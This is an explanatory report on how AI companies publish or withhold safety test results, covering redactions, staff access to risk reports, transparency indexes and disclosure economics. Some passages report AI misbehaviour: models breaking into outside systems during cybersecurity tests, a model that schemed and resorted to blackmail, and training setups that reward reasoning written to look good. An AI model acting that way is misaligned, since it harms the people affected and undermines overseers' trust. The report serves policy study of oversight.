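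Whether to publish the safeguard failure rate is harder to decide. Six of 2,000 attempts succeeded, or 0.3 percent. Even at that low rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts of similar quality would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and the company didn't block the account first. Publishing the rate might therefore encourage a patient attacker. But it wouldn't reveal which six attempts worked, and readers need the rate to judge the second half of the conclusion. The company should probably publish the rate and withhold the list of successful techniques until it has fixed the weaknesses they exploit.

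The company has good reason to withhold almost all of the task list and the transcripts. But without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the questions cover the difficult steps that keep people from making weapons or steps that any student could manage. Publishing two or three questions on harmless viruses would help, if experts agreed that they were safe to release and typical of the rest.

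A company has a real commercial reason to withhold a score when the test measures how well an unreleased model can do AI research, because rivals can learn from the pass rate alone how far ahead the company is. Anthropic nevertheless published such a score for its unreleased Model 2, so it evidently judged the commercial harm acceptable.

### When one reason covers for another

A company can usually fit an embarrassing passage under one of Anthropic's four grounds for withholding, even though embarrassment isn't one of them. The easiest ground to use is "other confidential business information". A finding that a model deceives its users is confidential, concerns the business, and would hurt the business if customers read it. Wan and colleagues add that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits from people those risks have harmed. Even sympathetic outsiders sometimes mix the categories.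 Charnock and colleagues, for example, include reputational damage from "concerning model behaviours" in their discussion of *security* risks.

Suppose a redacted passage explains that a biology filter failed for three weeks because of a fault in the company's own conversation-routing system. The label "intellectual property" is accurate, because the passage describes proprietary technology, but the company may also be relieved not to have to publish it. The employee who made the redaction may not be entirely sure which reason mattered more. Outsiders see a gap with the same label they would see if the passage explained how to train a model.

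METR read all five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and compared them with the reasons Anthropic gave for redacting them. Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate.

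These errors are small and don't suggest that Anthropic was hiding bad news. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm. METR had also found the redactions in the pilot report reasonable. Anthropic's decision to publish the failure of its contractor filters also counts against the suspicion that it redacts whatever is embarrassing. But a reader without METR's access could not have spotted even the one wrong label, or a serious problem if the passage had contained one.

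Outsiders can partly check a claim of trade secrecy by seeing whether the company publishes the same kind of detail when it is flattering. A company that gives the number of questions in its coding tests but not in its biology tests would find it hard to argue that the number is a trade secret.

The check works less well when a report doesn't mark what it omits. The research organisation GovAI welcomed risk reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but observed that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's grounds for redaction apply to text that was written and then removed, but an author can avoid writing a passage they expect to be controversial. Anthropic left some material out of the Opus 4.6 report and disclosed it only in private correspondence, including problems with the side-task experiments. No redaction label covered those problems, and METR did not review whether Anthropic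 was right to leave the material out.

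## What do employees get to see of their own company's test results?

Employees can see more of a company's test results than the public can, but few AI companies have published rules about how much more. Anthropic has the most explicit rule, promising to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and minimally redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance. This promise dates from version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic's policy page still listed as current on 2 December 2026.

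### How Anthropic's rule changed

The July rule is narrower than the one it replaced, but wider than the one in force a year earlier.

| Policy version | All regular-clearance staff | A smaller group of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Summaries, without highly sensitive information | Minimally redacted reports |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Unredacted reports | No separate rule |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Minimally redacted reports | Unredacted reports, for at least 200 employees |

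Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised the unredacted text only to the executives who approved it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some staff received the minimally redacted version so they could point out technical safety problems. In February 2026 Anthropic opened the full text to everyone with regular clearance, a rule it kept for about four and a half months.

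The reports also changed in February. The 2025 rule applied to two narrower documents, one for the case that a model was still safely below a danger threshold and the other for the case that its safeguards met the required standard. A risk report covers both subjects and the overall level of risk, so an employee who reads today's redacted version probably learns more than one who read a summary in 2025.

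Anthropic's change log explains the July change by saying that some information may be both "material to our risk assessment" and so sensitive that fewer staff should have it, especially as the company grows. The passages most employees can no longer read may therefore affect the assessment's conclusion. Anthropic aims to keep redactions in the staff version to a minimum, but its promise to disclose every redaction covers only the public version.

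The policy also doesn't define regular clearance or specify who chooses the 200 readers and on what grounds. The fixed minimum of 200 becomes a smaller share of the staff as the company grows, from one in ten at 2,000 employees to one in twenty-five at 5,000.

Readers are promised the final report, which the chief executive and the safety officer have already approved. Some employees can comment on an earlier draft. The February version required comments from "separate internal reviewers", while the July version only requires Anthropic to ask for comprehensive internal feedback, without specifying from whom.

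### What other companies have published

OpenAI's policy is the closest to Anthropic's. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, employees may request a summary of the test results and of the recommendation that an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, made based on them, though OpenAI may leave out highly sensitive information. This policy is more like Anthropic's 2025 rule than its current one, and it helps only employees who know they can ask.

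Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, assessments of a model's capabilities go to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. The framework does not appear to promise them to other staff. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any rule on what employees may see. Google DeepMind does have one for governments, and told the Future of Life Institute that it aims to share relevant information with the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with.

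Outsiders have done little to find out what employees see of their own company's test results. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies three questions about internal deployment: when outside testers finished their work, how much testing the company requires, and which safeguards it uses. None concerned what employees learn about the results. xAI did not answer the survey, and the index does not cover Microsoft.

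A company without a published rule may still share a great deal with its employees. It could, for example, post every test result on an internal website. But it could also stop without anyone outside noticing, whereas Anthropic had to record its July change in public.

### What wide sharing can achieve

The most ordinary benefit of sharing the full report widely is that more readers find more mistakes. Suppose the invented company from the earlier sections has 3,000 employees. In its full risk report, the company writes that the biology filter failed for three weeks, but it actually failed for five, and only four engineers know this. If everyone receives the full report, any of the four can correct it. If the company gives it to 200 employees chosen at random, there is only about a 24 percent chance that the group includes any of the four. Those who aren't chosen receive a version without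 the passage about the filter, so they don't know that it contains a mistake.

The company would do better to choose readers based on what they know, for example by including someone from every team whose systems the report describes. But it can't always predict who will notice an error that the writers missed.

Employees with the full report can also compare it with the public version, and Anthropic relies on them to do so. Its policy requires an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that dramatically accelerates AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions. The safety officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust decides whether a report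 is significantly redacted. Anthropic adds that a large number of employees will have the unredacted report and "will be in a position to raise concerns" if they think it is.

These employees cannot start a review themselves. They have to persuade someone who can, and the executives with that power have already approved the report. The trust may be a better audience, because in April 2026 it gained the power to request an outside review of any report, whether or not the two conditions apply. A month earlier, GovAI had objected that independent review was compulsory only under narrow conditions, and that Anthropic itself decided what to redact.

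The July change weakened this check by reducing the number of people who are sure to have both versions. How much that matters depends on who the 200 are. Safety researchers and engineers from different teams would probably notice a misleading redaction. Managers who had worked on the launch might notice it too, but would have less reason to complain.

Access also lets employees decide what they are willing to work on. An engineer asked to switch off the biology filter for a large customer might refuse if she knew that the model without safeguards had outscored the virologists, but the request would look harmless if she knew only the safeguarded model's low score. Employees also usually need to know what the tests found to recognise and report a breach of the company's safety framework.

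Test results sometimes arrive too late to inform employees' decisions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their safety tests after many internal teams had already started using the model for normal work. Those employees could not have consulted the outside results before they started, whatever OpenAI's rules on sharing them. The index recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins.

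### What it can cost

The more people who can read a report, the more likely it is to leak. If each reader had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking it, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 18 percent with 200 readers and about 95 percent with 3,000. These figures are only illustrative, because the rate is invented and leaks are not really independent of one another.

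The same arithmetic applies to finding mistakes. If one reader in a hundred would notice a particular flaw, 200 readers have an 87 percent chance of catching it, and the other 2,800 can add at most 13 points. This is a good argument for a rule like Anthropic's when the flaw is one that any careful reader might see, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the scores, but not when only a few people could recognise it, such as the wrong duration for the filter failure. So the choice between 200 readers and 3,000 depends largely on which kind of mistake is more common in risk reports, and nobody outside the companies has the data to tell.

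Researchers who join a rival company can pass on confidential information from memory, without taking any documents. Such moves are common in AI, and California, where most of the large American developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. A researcher could remember a number like the estimate of growth in effective compute that Anthropic redacted from its 2025 pilot report, which was useful to rivals and also mattered to METR's assessment of the risk. Such a number would fit Anthropic's description of information that is both material and highly sensitive, though the company has not disclosed what it now withholds from most of its staff.

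Foreign intelligence services are a more serious worry, because they need only one recruit or one hijacked account. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its main security standard, ASL-3, to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that run its models. One reason it gave was that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing a model. That reasoning doesn't apply to test reports, because anyone who can open a report can photograph the screen, whereas stealing a model requires copying enormous files past security controls.

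The danger of biological detail is a very good reason to restrict a test, but a much weaker reason to restrict a risk report. An employee can follow most of the company's reasoning without seeing the questions or the marking key, and if a report does contain a dangerous passage, the company usually needs to remove only a few lines.

### Need-to-know access

Companies that want to limit these risks commonly use need-to-know access. A clearance level means the company trusts a person with a certain kind of information. A need-to-know rule also requires that the person need the specific information for their work. For example, a biologist with the highest clearance could read the virology transcripts but not the list of successful jailbreaks.

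In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for a system that would include several clearance levels, labels for how sensitive each kind of data is, and separate permissions for each role. The plans were meant to reduce the risk from employees themselves and to limit the damage from an outside attack, since an intruder who takes over one employee's account can reach only what that employee can reach. Both are sound reasons, and METR protects what AI companies tell it in much the same way.

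The drawback is that people who each know part of a problem may never put the parts together. In the invented company, the biology team knows that the model without its safeguards outperforms virologists. The safeguards team knows that the filter stops nearly all jailbreaks. The sales team knows that forty trusted customers are exempt from the filter, as some of Anthropic's trusted users are in reality. The security team knows that an intruder took over one of those customers' accounts last month.

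Each team could reasonably believe its own part was under control, but together the facts mean that an intruder may have had unfiltered access to a model that could help someone make progress towards a biological weapon. Under a strict need-to-know rule, only the executives who receive all four teams' reports can see this. They receive summaries, have little time to read them, and are under the most pressure to keep to the launch schedule. If they miss the connection, nobody below them knows enough to point it out.

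A risk report reduces this problem by bringing the evidence about abilities, safeguards and overall risk into one document, so its readers can notice connections that the separate teams can't. This makes the 200 full copies more valuable than you might expect from their number, provided they go to people in different parts of the company and not just to those who already have most of the information.

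A company without such a report, or one that shows it only to executives, has to rely on some internal body to see all the evidence and act on it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Some people there may well see all the evidence, but that would be of limited use if they could not stop a deployment.

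### When employees cannot speak outside

Employees' access to test results can work as a check even if they share nothing outside the company. When the four engineers correct the reported length of the filter failure, the public report becomes more accurate. Most errors in a risk report are probably honest mistakes that its authors would gladly fix. A disagreement is harder to resolve when the executives understand the objection and decide to publish anyway.

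Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, contract terms that forbid criticism of a company, in ways that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any such clause it offers cannot cover safety concerns, and the employee may disclose that the clause exists. This protects employees' right to give an opinion but doesn't allow them to reveal redacted passages, which would normally still be confidential.

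An employee could therefore announce that the public report understates biological risks, but could not quote the passage that shows it. The company could reply that the full report supports its conclusion, and the employee could not respond with the evidence without breaking a contract. Readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing that evidence. Some laws let employees take it to the authorities, but usually not to the public.

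If forty of the 200 readers signed a statement that the public version was misleading, that would be strong evidence, even if none of them revealed any of the full text. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence that the public version isn't misleading. Employees who disagree may stay quiet to keep their jobs, or because they think they can achieve more from inside the company.

The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable in quality, but judged that the company had undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A Meta employee who saw alarming test results would have good reason to doubt that the policy would protect her if she spoke about them.

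Closer monitoring could have a similar effect. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work once its models can automate AI research, and to have AI search the logs for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". This should make spies easier to catch. But an automated monitor may also flag an employee who opens many reports to compare public claims with private evidence, because somebody preparing a leak might do much the same. Anthropic could reduce the problem by telling staff that it expects them to make such comparisons.

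David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI shows that access to test results can achieve little on its own. Few people can have been better placed than Robinson to compare what OpenAI knew with what it published. He had led transparency work on the company's safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had also written the safety reports for twelve launches in his three and a half years there.

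In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and his complaint was not about being denied test results, so a rule giving staff more access to them would probably not have satisfied him. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

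Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. His criticism is about what the companies do with their knowledge, so it helps little in deciding whether their employees see enough of the test results.

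## How much do published reports leave out?

Only an employee with both the internal and published versions of a report can see what the company removed. Several research groups have tried to measure what published reports leave out by listing what a good disclosure would contain and checking each company's documents against the list.

A gap in a published report is easy to misread because it can have several causes. Suppose a company's system card gives no score for its virus-culture test. The company may never have run the test, or it may have run it and withheld the score. It may also have reported the result only in a vague sentence like "we found no significant biological risk", without stating which version of the model it tested or how the model performed. A company that never ran the test has no score to withhold and needs to do more testing, though people tend to call all three cases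 secrecy. A company that wrote the vague sentence could probably fix it in an afternoon by adding the score and the number of questions.

### Promises, disclosures and grades

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored what twelve companies promise in their safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gives the reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can identify exactly which ones it disputes. The totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

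Commitments to share evaluation results varied much more, from 0 to 77 percent, and no company promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. The top score is more useful because if one company can promise most of what Stelling and colleagues ask for, its competitors will struggle to argue that doing so is impractical. The same argument applies to whole frameworks, since a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

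But these scores measure written commitments, and as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company's conduct may differ from them. A company that scored 0 percent for sharing results might still publish a great deal, and one that scored 77 percent might not do what it promised. Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" can also make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word, because they are compatible with almost any conduct. The scores are also a year old, and several companies have rewritten their frameworks since.

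Wan and colleagues looked instead at what companies had disclosed. Most of their hundred criteria concern matters other than safety tests, such as training data and energy use. They found that only four of the thirteen companies had tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only one had published a risk evaluation that an outsider could reproduce.

These two counts are the indexes' most direct evidence of how much companies publish about their safety tests. The count of four still combines different failings, because a company could lose the point for not testing, keeping its results private or publishing them late.

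The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of that fall may be because the 2025 index was harder to score well on. Wan and colleagues changed many of the criteria, and they had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

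An earlier edition of the index suggests that much of what companies leave out isn't secret. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and those also scored in 2023 released new information on an average of 16.6 criteria each, apparently because nobody had asked for it before or thought it worth the work. Most of this information was about data workers, computing power and usage policies, so the same may not be true of safety test results, which are more likely to embarrass a company.

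The Future of Life Institute relies more on judgement. For its July 2026 index, seven reviewers read evidence organised under 37 indicators and graded nine companies in six areas. Two of these areas, risk assessment and information sharing, are relevant to test results. Risk assessment covers which dangerous abilities a company tests for, how hard it tries to draw them out, and how much outsiders take part. Information sharing covers incident reports, openness about extreme risks, and several less relevant matters.

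| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

Every company's grade for information sharing was at least as high as its grade for risk assessment. This doesn't establish that too little testing is a bigger problem than too little publishing, because the information-sharing grade also depends on whether a company answered the institute's own survey, what it says about regulation, and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Each reviewer also decided how to weigh the indicators. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed.

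The institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, citing the lack of data on AI research and development as an example. An outsider can't tell from this gap whether xAI didn't test its models' ability to automate AI research, or tested it and published nothing. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, though its answers might have settled the matter.

All three studies rely on public documents and what companies chose to tell the researchers, so they can't distinguish a company that withholds an alarming result from one that withholds a dull one. They also give credit for clear, detailed statements that are false, unless someone outside the company already knows they are false.

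### Sixty percent without safeguards, two percent with them

A company can publish a precise safety score and still leave out information readers need if it reports results only from before or only from after mitigations were added. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that either result is misleading on its own.

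A model might give dangerous help in 60 percent of trials without safeguards and 2 percent with them. If the company publishes only the 2 percent figure, readers can't distinguish this model from one that scores 2 percent even without safeguards because it lacks almost all knowledge of dangerous biology. If someone stole the first model and removed its safeguards, it would give dangerous help thirty times as often as the second.

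If the company publishes only the 60 percent figure, readers know the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But they don't know whether the safeguards bring the figure down to 2 percent or only to 50, so they can't judge whether releasing the model was reasonable.

A reader needs both figures, not just the 2 percent, to estimate the effect of a partial failure. Suppose people make 10,000 dangerous requests in a year. If the safeguards work everywhere, about 200 succeed. Now suppose that 5 percent of the requests come through a route where the safeguards are off, much as Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors. Of those 500 requests, 300 succeed, along with 190 of the other 9,500, so the total more than doubles to 490.

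Bowen and colleagues draw practical advice from the four possible combinations:

- A model with no dangerous abilities that reliably refuses dangerous requests is probably safe to release in any form.
- A model with no dangerous abilities that often complies may still be safe to release, but its developer needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable one.
- A dangerous model that reliably refuses may be suitable for a chat service, where the company controls access. The company shouldn't let people download it, because they could train the refusals away.
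- A dangerous model that often complies needs stronger safeguards before any release.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) also tests the idea on four models that were already public. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger the safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

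OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 percent of the chemistry questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15 percent. Gemini answered only 45 percent of the chemistry questions correctly. So o1 looks like GPT-4o if you consider only knowledge, and like Gemini if you consider only refusals. This comparison illustrates the argument well but doesn't measure real danger, because the researchers chose their cut-offs for "high" knowledge and compliance arbitrarily, and somebody who can answer chemistry questions can't necessarily make a weapon.

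Even when a company publishes both figures, the 2 percent in the example means little unless the company explains how hard its testers tried to get around the safeguards. If they only made direct requests, a skilled attacker would do better. Bowen and colleagues treat any post-mitigation result as a lower bound on the harm, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

The 60 percent figure has a different weakness, because it may come from a model built only for testing. Companies may train a model to refuse dangerous requests while they train it to do everything else, so an unguarded version may not exist until somebody makes one. If a company makes that version badly, its score will be too low. Meta, for instance, described some of its cyberattack tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests.

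Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and found that few companies gave results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported biological and chemical tests on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but didn't explain how often those versions refused and gave no results with safeguards. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Meta's public account of testing Llama 3.1 for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons risks amounted to one sentence: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". That sentence doesn't specify whether the model had its safeguards on, or how large an uplift would have counted as meaningful. These models are all old now, but readers can check new reports for the same omissions.

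### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cards

OpenAI did best in that review. Its system card for o1 gave scores both with and without safeguards and described the tests behind them. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave results only for the model with safeguards. It mentioned that the model refused more often than earlier ones but didn't give the rate. Results without safeguards were especially important for Gemini 1.5 because Google let customers train it further on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

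Google has since started to publish more. In November 2025, it released a separate report on severe risks alongside the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, so a reader who opens only the model card will miss much of the evidence. OpenAI usually puts such results in the system card itself. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the two companies the same grades for risk assessment and for information sharing. This is some evidence that Google has caught up, although the grades cover much more than these documents.

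Both companies have published cards late. Bowen and colleagues noted that when OpenAI launched its research tool Deep Research in February 2025, it rated the underlying model "medium" risk and promised to publish a system card later. It published the card about three weeks after the launch. Google took about as long to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in late March of that year. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable.

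A three-week delay matters because journalists review a new model and customers decide whether to use it during those weeks. A late card also leaves it unclear whether the company finished its tests before the launch. OpenAI's judgement about GPT-4.1 may well have been right, but outsiders had no test results to check it against, and a company could use the same argument for any model it considered unremarkable.

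Companies that publish long reports promptly don't always get credit for it. Anthropic released a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 around the time of the model's launch in May 2025. The headlines were about a model that "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail", and Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

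Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is a good test of how much even a long and fairly frank document leaves out. The 186-page report covers events up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic assesses the risks from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's or users' intentions), automated AI research, existing chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, two of the four ratings got worse, but none is higher than "low".

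The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic does not list cyberattacks among the main threats. It is odd, because Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment after its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company tests for cyberattack abilities and isn't hiding the subject, but it doesn't publish a rating of the risk it sees in those abilities.

The report also covers Model 1, another unreleased model, which Anthropic describes as broadly similar to Mythos 5 and doesn't expect to use widely, even internally. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". It scored about 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's general capability index, with wide error bars. Mowshowitz estimates the difference at roughly a month of progress.

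Some test results for Model 2 are missing from the public record because Anthropic had not run the tests. The Next Web reported that the model had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic did review the model before using it widely inside the company, and first tried it in places with better controls. But this review was much shorter than the one before a public release, and consisted mostly of discussions among key staff. Anthropic also acknowledges that the evidence for such early reviews comes largely from older versions of a model. Even if Anthropic published everything it knew about Model 2, readers would therefore still have less information than an ordinary system card provides.

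Anthropic has become more specific about its redactions. In April 2026, it opened a risk update on the model Mythos Preview with a general notice that some text was missing. By August, its policy required it to disclose each redaction.

Disclosing a redaction doesn't show readers how much the missing text matters, but Anthropic has published some unusual evidence on this. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal documents, code and staff chat channels, and asked whether the draft misalignment section of its report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model's 24-minute review, published in the report, called the section candid and largely faithful. It also criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. The model wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and that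 the omission left the public record "poorer".

A model's opinion of its own maker deserves some caution, since Anthropic trained the model and decided what to publish. But Anthropic had little to gain from publishing criticism of its redactions, and it called the criticisms fair. It still left the incident out of the published report. Some outsiders have probably read about the incident, because METR staff used the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

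Besides its redactions, the report omits some failures of Anthropic's own safety procedures. Anthropic describes several, but calls them only a "representative sample". Some of the descriptions are very precise. For example, Anthropic meant to keep models' private reasoning away from the systems that score their answers in training, because a model that earns rewards for its reasoning may learn to write what looks good. It estimates that the reasoning leaked in 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 0.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A reader might respond to those figures by trusting Mythos Preview's reasoning a little less. But outsiders can't tell how many failures the sample came from, so they can't work out how often Anthropic's procedures fail.

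Anthropic didn't know about the most serious omission in its previous report, from February 2026. The report rated the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low, but Anthropic had not considered the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The biological-weapons filters on those platforms had been off since May 2025. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so the usual reviews could not catch the problem.

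Anthropic found the gap in April and later had another of its models search the conversations. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, almost all from Anthropic's own teams or from people hired to attack the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic now rates the February risk as low instead of very low and believes the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

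No index could have caught this, because anyone scoring the February report for openness would have given Anthropic credit for a clear rating supported by pages of argument, even though the rating was wrong. Even the unredacted text didn't mention the contractors, so an employee who read it would not have learned about them there.

Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests covered 141,006 runs and found three break-ins. In a follow-up letter, Casar asked whether the company could now confirm that there had been no others. There had been a fourth, in January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed it because the first review left out a set of transcripts. The company discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

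## Would compulsory publication make companies test less?

Anthropic found the fourth break-in while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of outside readers made the company look harder at its own records. Economists who study disclosure have worried about the opposite effect. A company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to test, because nobody can make it publish results it doesn't have. The theory behind this worry began with the more hopeful idea that companies would publish nearly everything without any law.

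### Why silence should look like bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a sealed box that holds anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. A seller who promises nothing must have an empty box. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) likewise concludes that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

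Suppose many AI companies have tested their products, and the products' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose also that customers pay more for a product they believe is safer. If every company keeps quiet, customers assume the average, 0.5, so every company above 0.5 gains by publishing. The companies still silent then average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too. This continues until every company has published except the worst, which has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling.

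Voluntary disclosure is often incomplete in real markets. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the evidence, including a study of salad dressing. Before American law required nutrition labels, many makers of high-fat dressings left the fat content off the bottle, although it was cheap to disclose. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once the law required the figure, so customers evidently hadn't inferred the high fat content from its absence. Only about half of American health insurers of one type chose to publish quality ratings, and some that didn't were as good as some that did.

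### When publishing is costly

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure has a cost, such as the expense of having a result checked or the value of what rivals learn from it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the calculation. Call the cost c, measured on the same scale as safety, and call the level of safety at which companies start to publish T. A company exactly at T does equally well either way. If it publishes, it gets T − c. If it keeps quiet, customers judge it by the average of the silent companies, which is T/2 because they are spread evenly between 0 and T. So:

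T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

With c = 0.1, the least safe 20 percent of companies stay silent, and customers judge them all at 0.1. A company at 0.15 would have only 0.05 left after the cost of publishing, so it stays silent. With c = 0.3, 60 percent stay silent, and customers can't distinguish a company at 0.59, which is safer than average, from one at 0.01. Once c reaches 0.5, no company publishes.

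In this example, each reduction of 0.1 in the cost leads another 20 percent of companies to publish, which is a good argument for redactions that actually protect trade secrets. A company that doesn't yet know its own result would do better, on average, to commit itself never to publish. Customers' guesses are right on average, so publishing doesn't raise what the companies earn as a group, and each one that publishes pays c. The company would regret the commitment, though, if it turned out to be very safe.

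Smith notes that Verrecchia's approach is commonly criticised for assuming that the cost of publishing is the same whatever the company has found. This assumption is unlikely to hold for AI. A dull result costs almost nothing to publish, while an alarming one brings bad headlines, and a result from an unusually capable model may also help rivals. The cost is therefore probably highest for the results that outsiders most need.

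### When nobody knows whether the company tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would not help a competitor. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether the managers have it. Suppose that publishing is free, but three of every twelve companies have not run the test and can't prove that they haven't. Of the nine that have, the three with safety below one third keep quiet. Customers see six silent companies. The untested ones average 0.5 and the ones hiding a bad result average about 0.17, so customers judge all six at one third, which is higher than the actual safety of the three hiding a result.

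*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes how companies that stay silent about bad test results benefit because customers can't tell them apart from companies that don't know their own risks. Customers therefore think worse of the untested companies than they should. xAI's data on the automation of AI research could be missing because xAI didn't run the tests or because it withheld bad results.

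### A duty to publish whatever you find

Now suppose a law requires every company to publish any result it has. The three companies that were hiding bad results must publish them. Customers then know that a company that publishes nothing hasn't tested, so they judge it at 0.5 instead of one third. The law exposes the bad results, but it also means customers no longer mark a company down for not testing.

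Without the law, an untested company gains about 0.22 on average by running the test, because it can publish a good score and is no worse off if it hides a bad one. With the law, it gains nothing on average, because its standing starts at 0.5 and the test is as likely to lower it as to raise it. If the test costs anything, a company that cares only about customers' opinions won't run it.

This is a simplified version of Polinsky and Shavell's argument. In their full model, companies can adjust their prices after a test, so testing is still worth something to them under a duty to publish, but less than without one. They find that either rule can be better for society, because the duty gives customers the bad results, but voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and therefore more published good results.

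Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) write in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." According to Polinsky and Shavell, the paper treats testing as free, so expense doesn't explain the seller's decision not to test. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of having tested and hidden the result, so the seller may as well test and publish. A duty to disclose lets buyers believe that a silent seller hasn't tested. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) find in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information.

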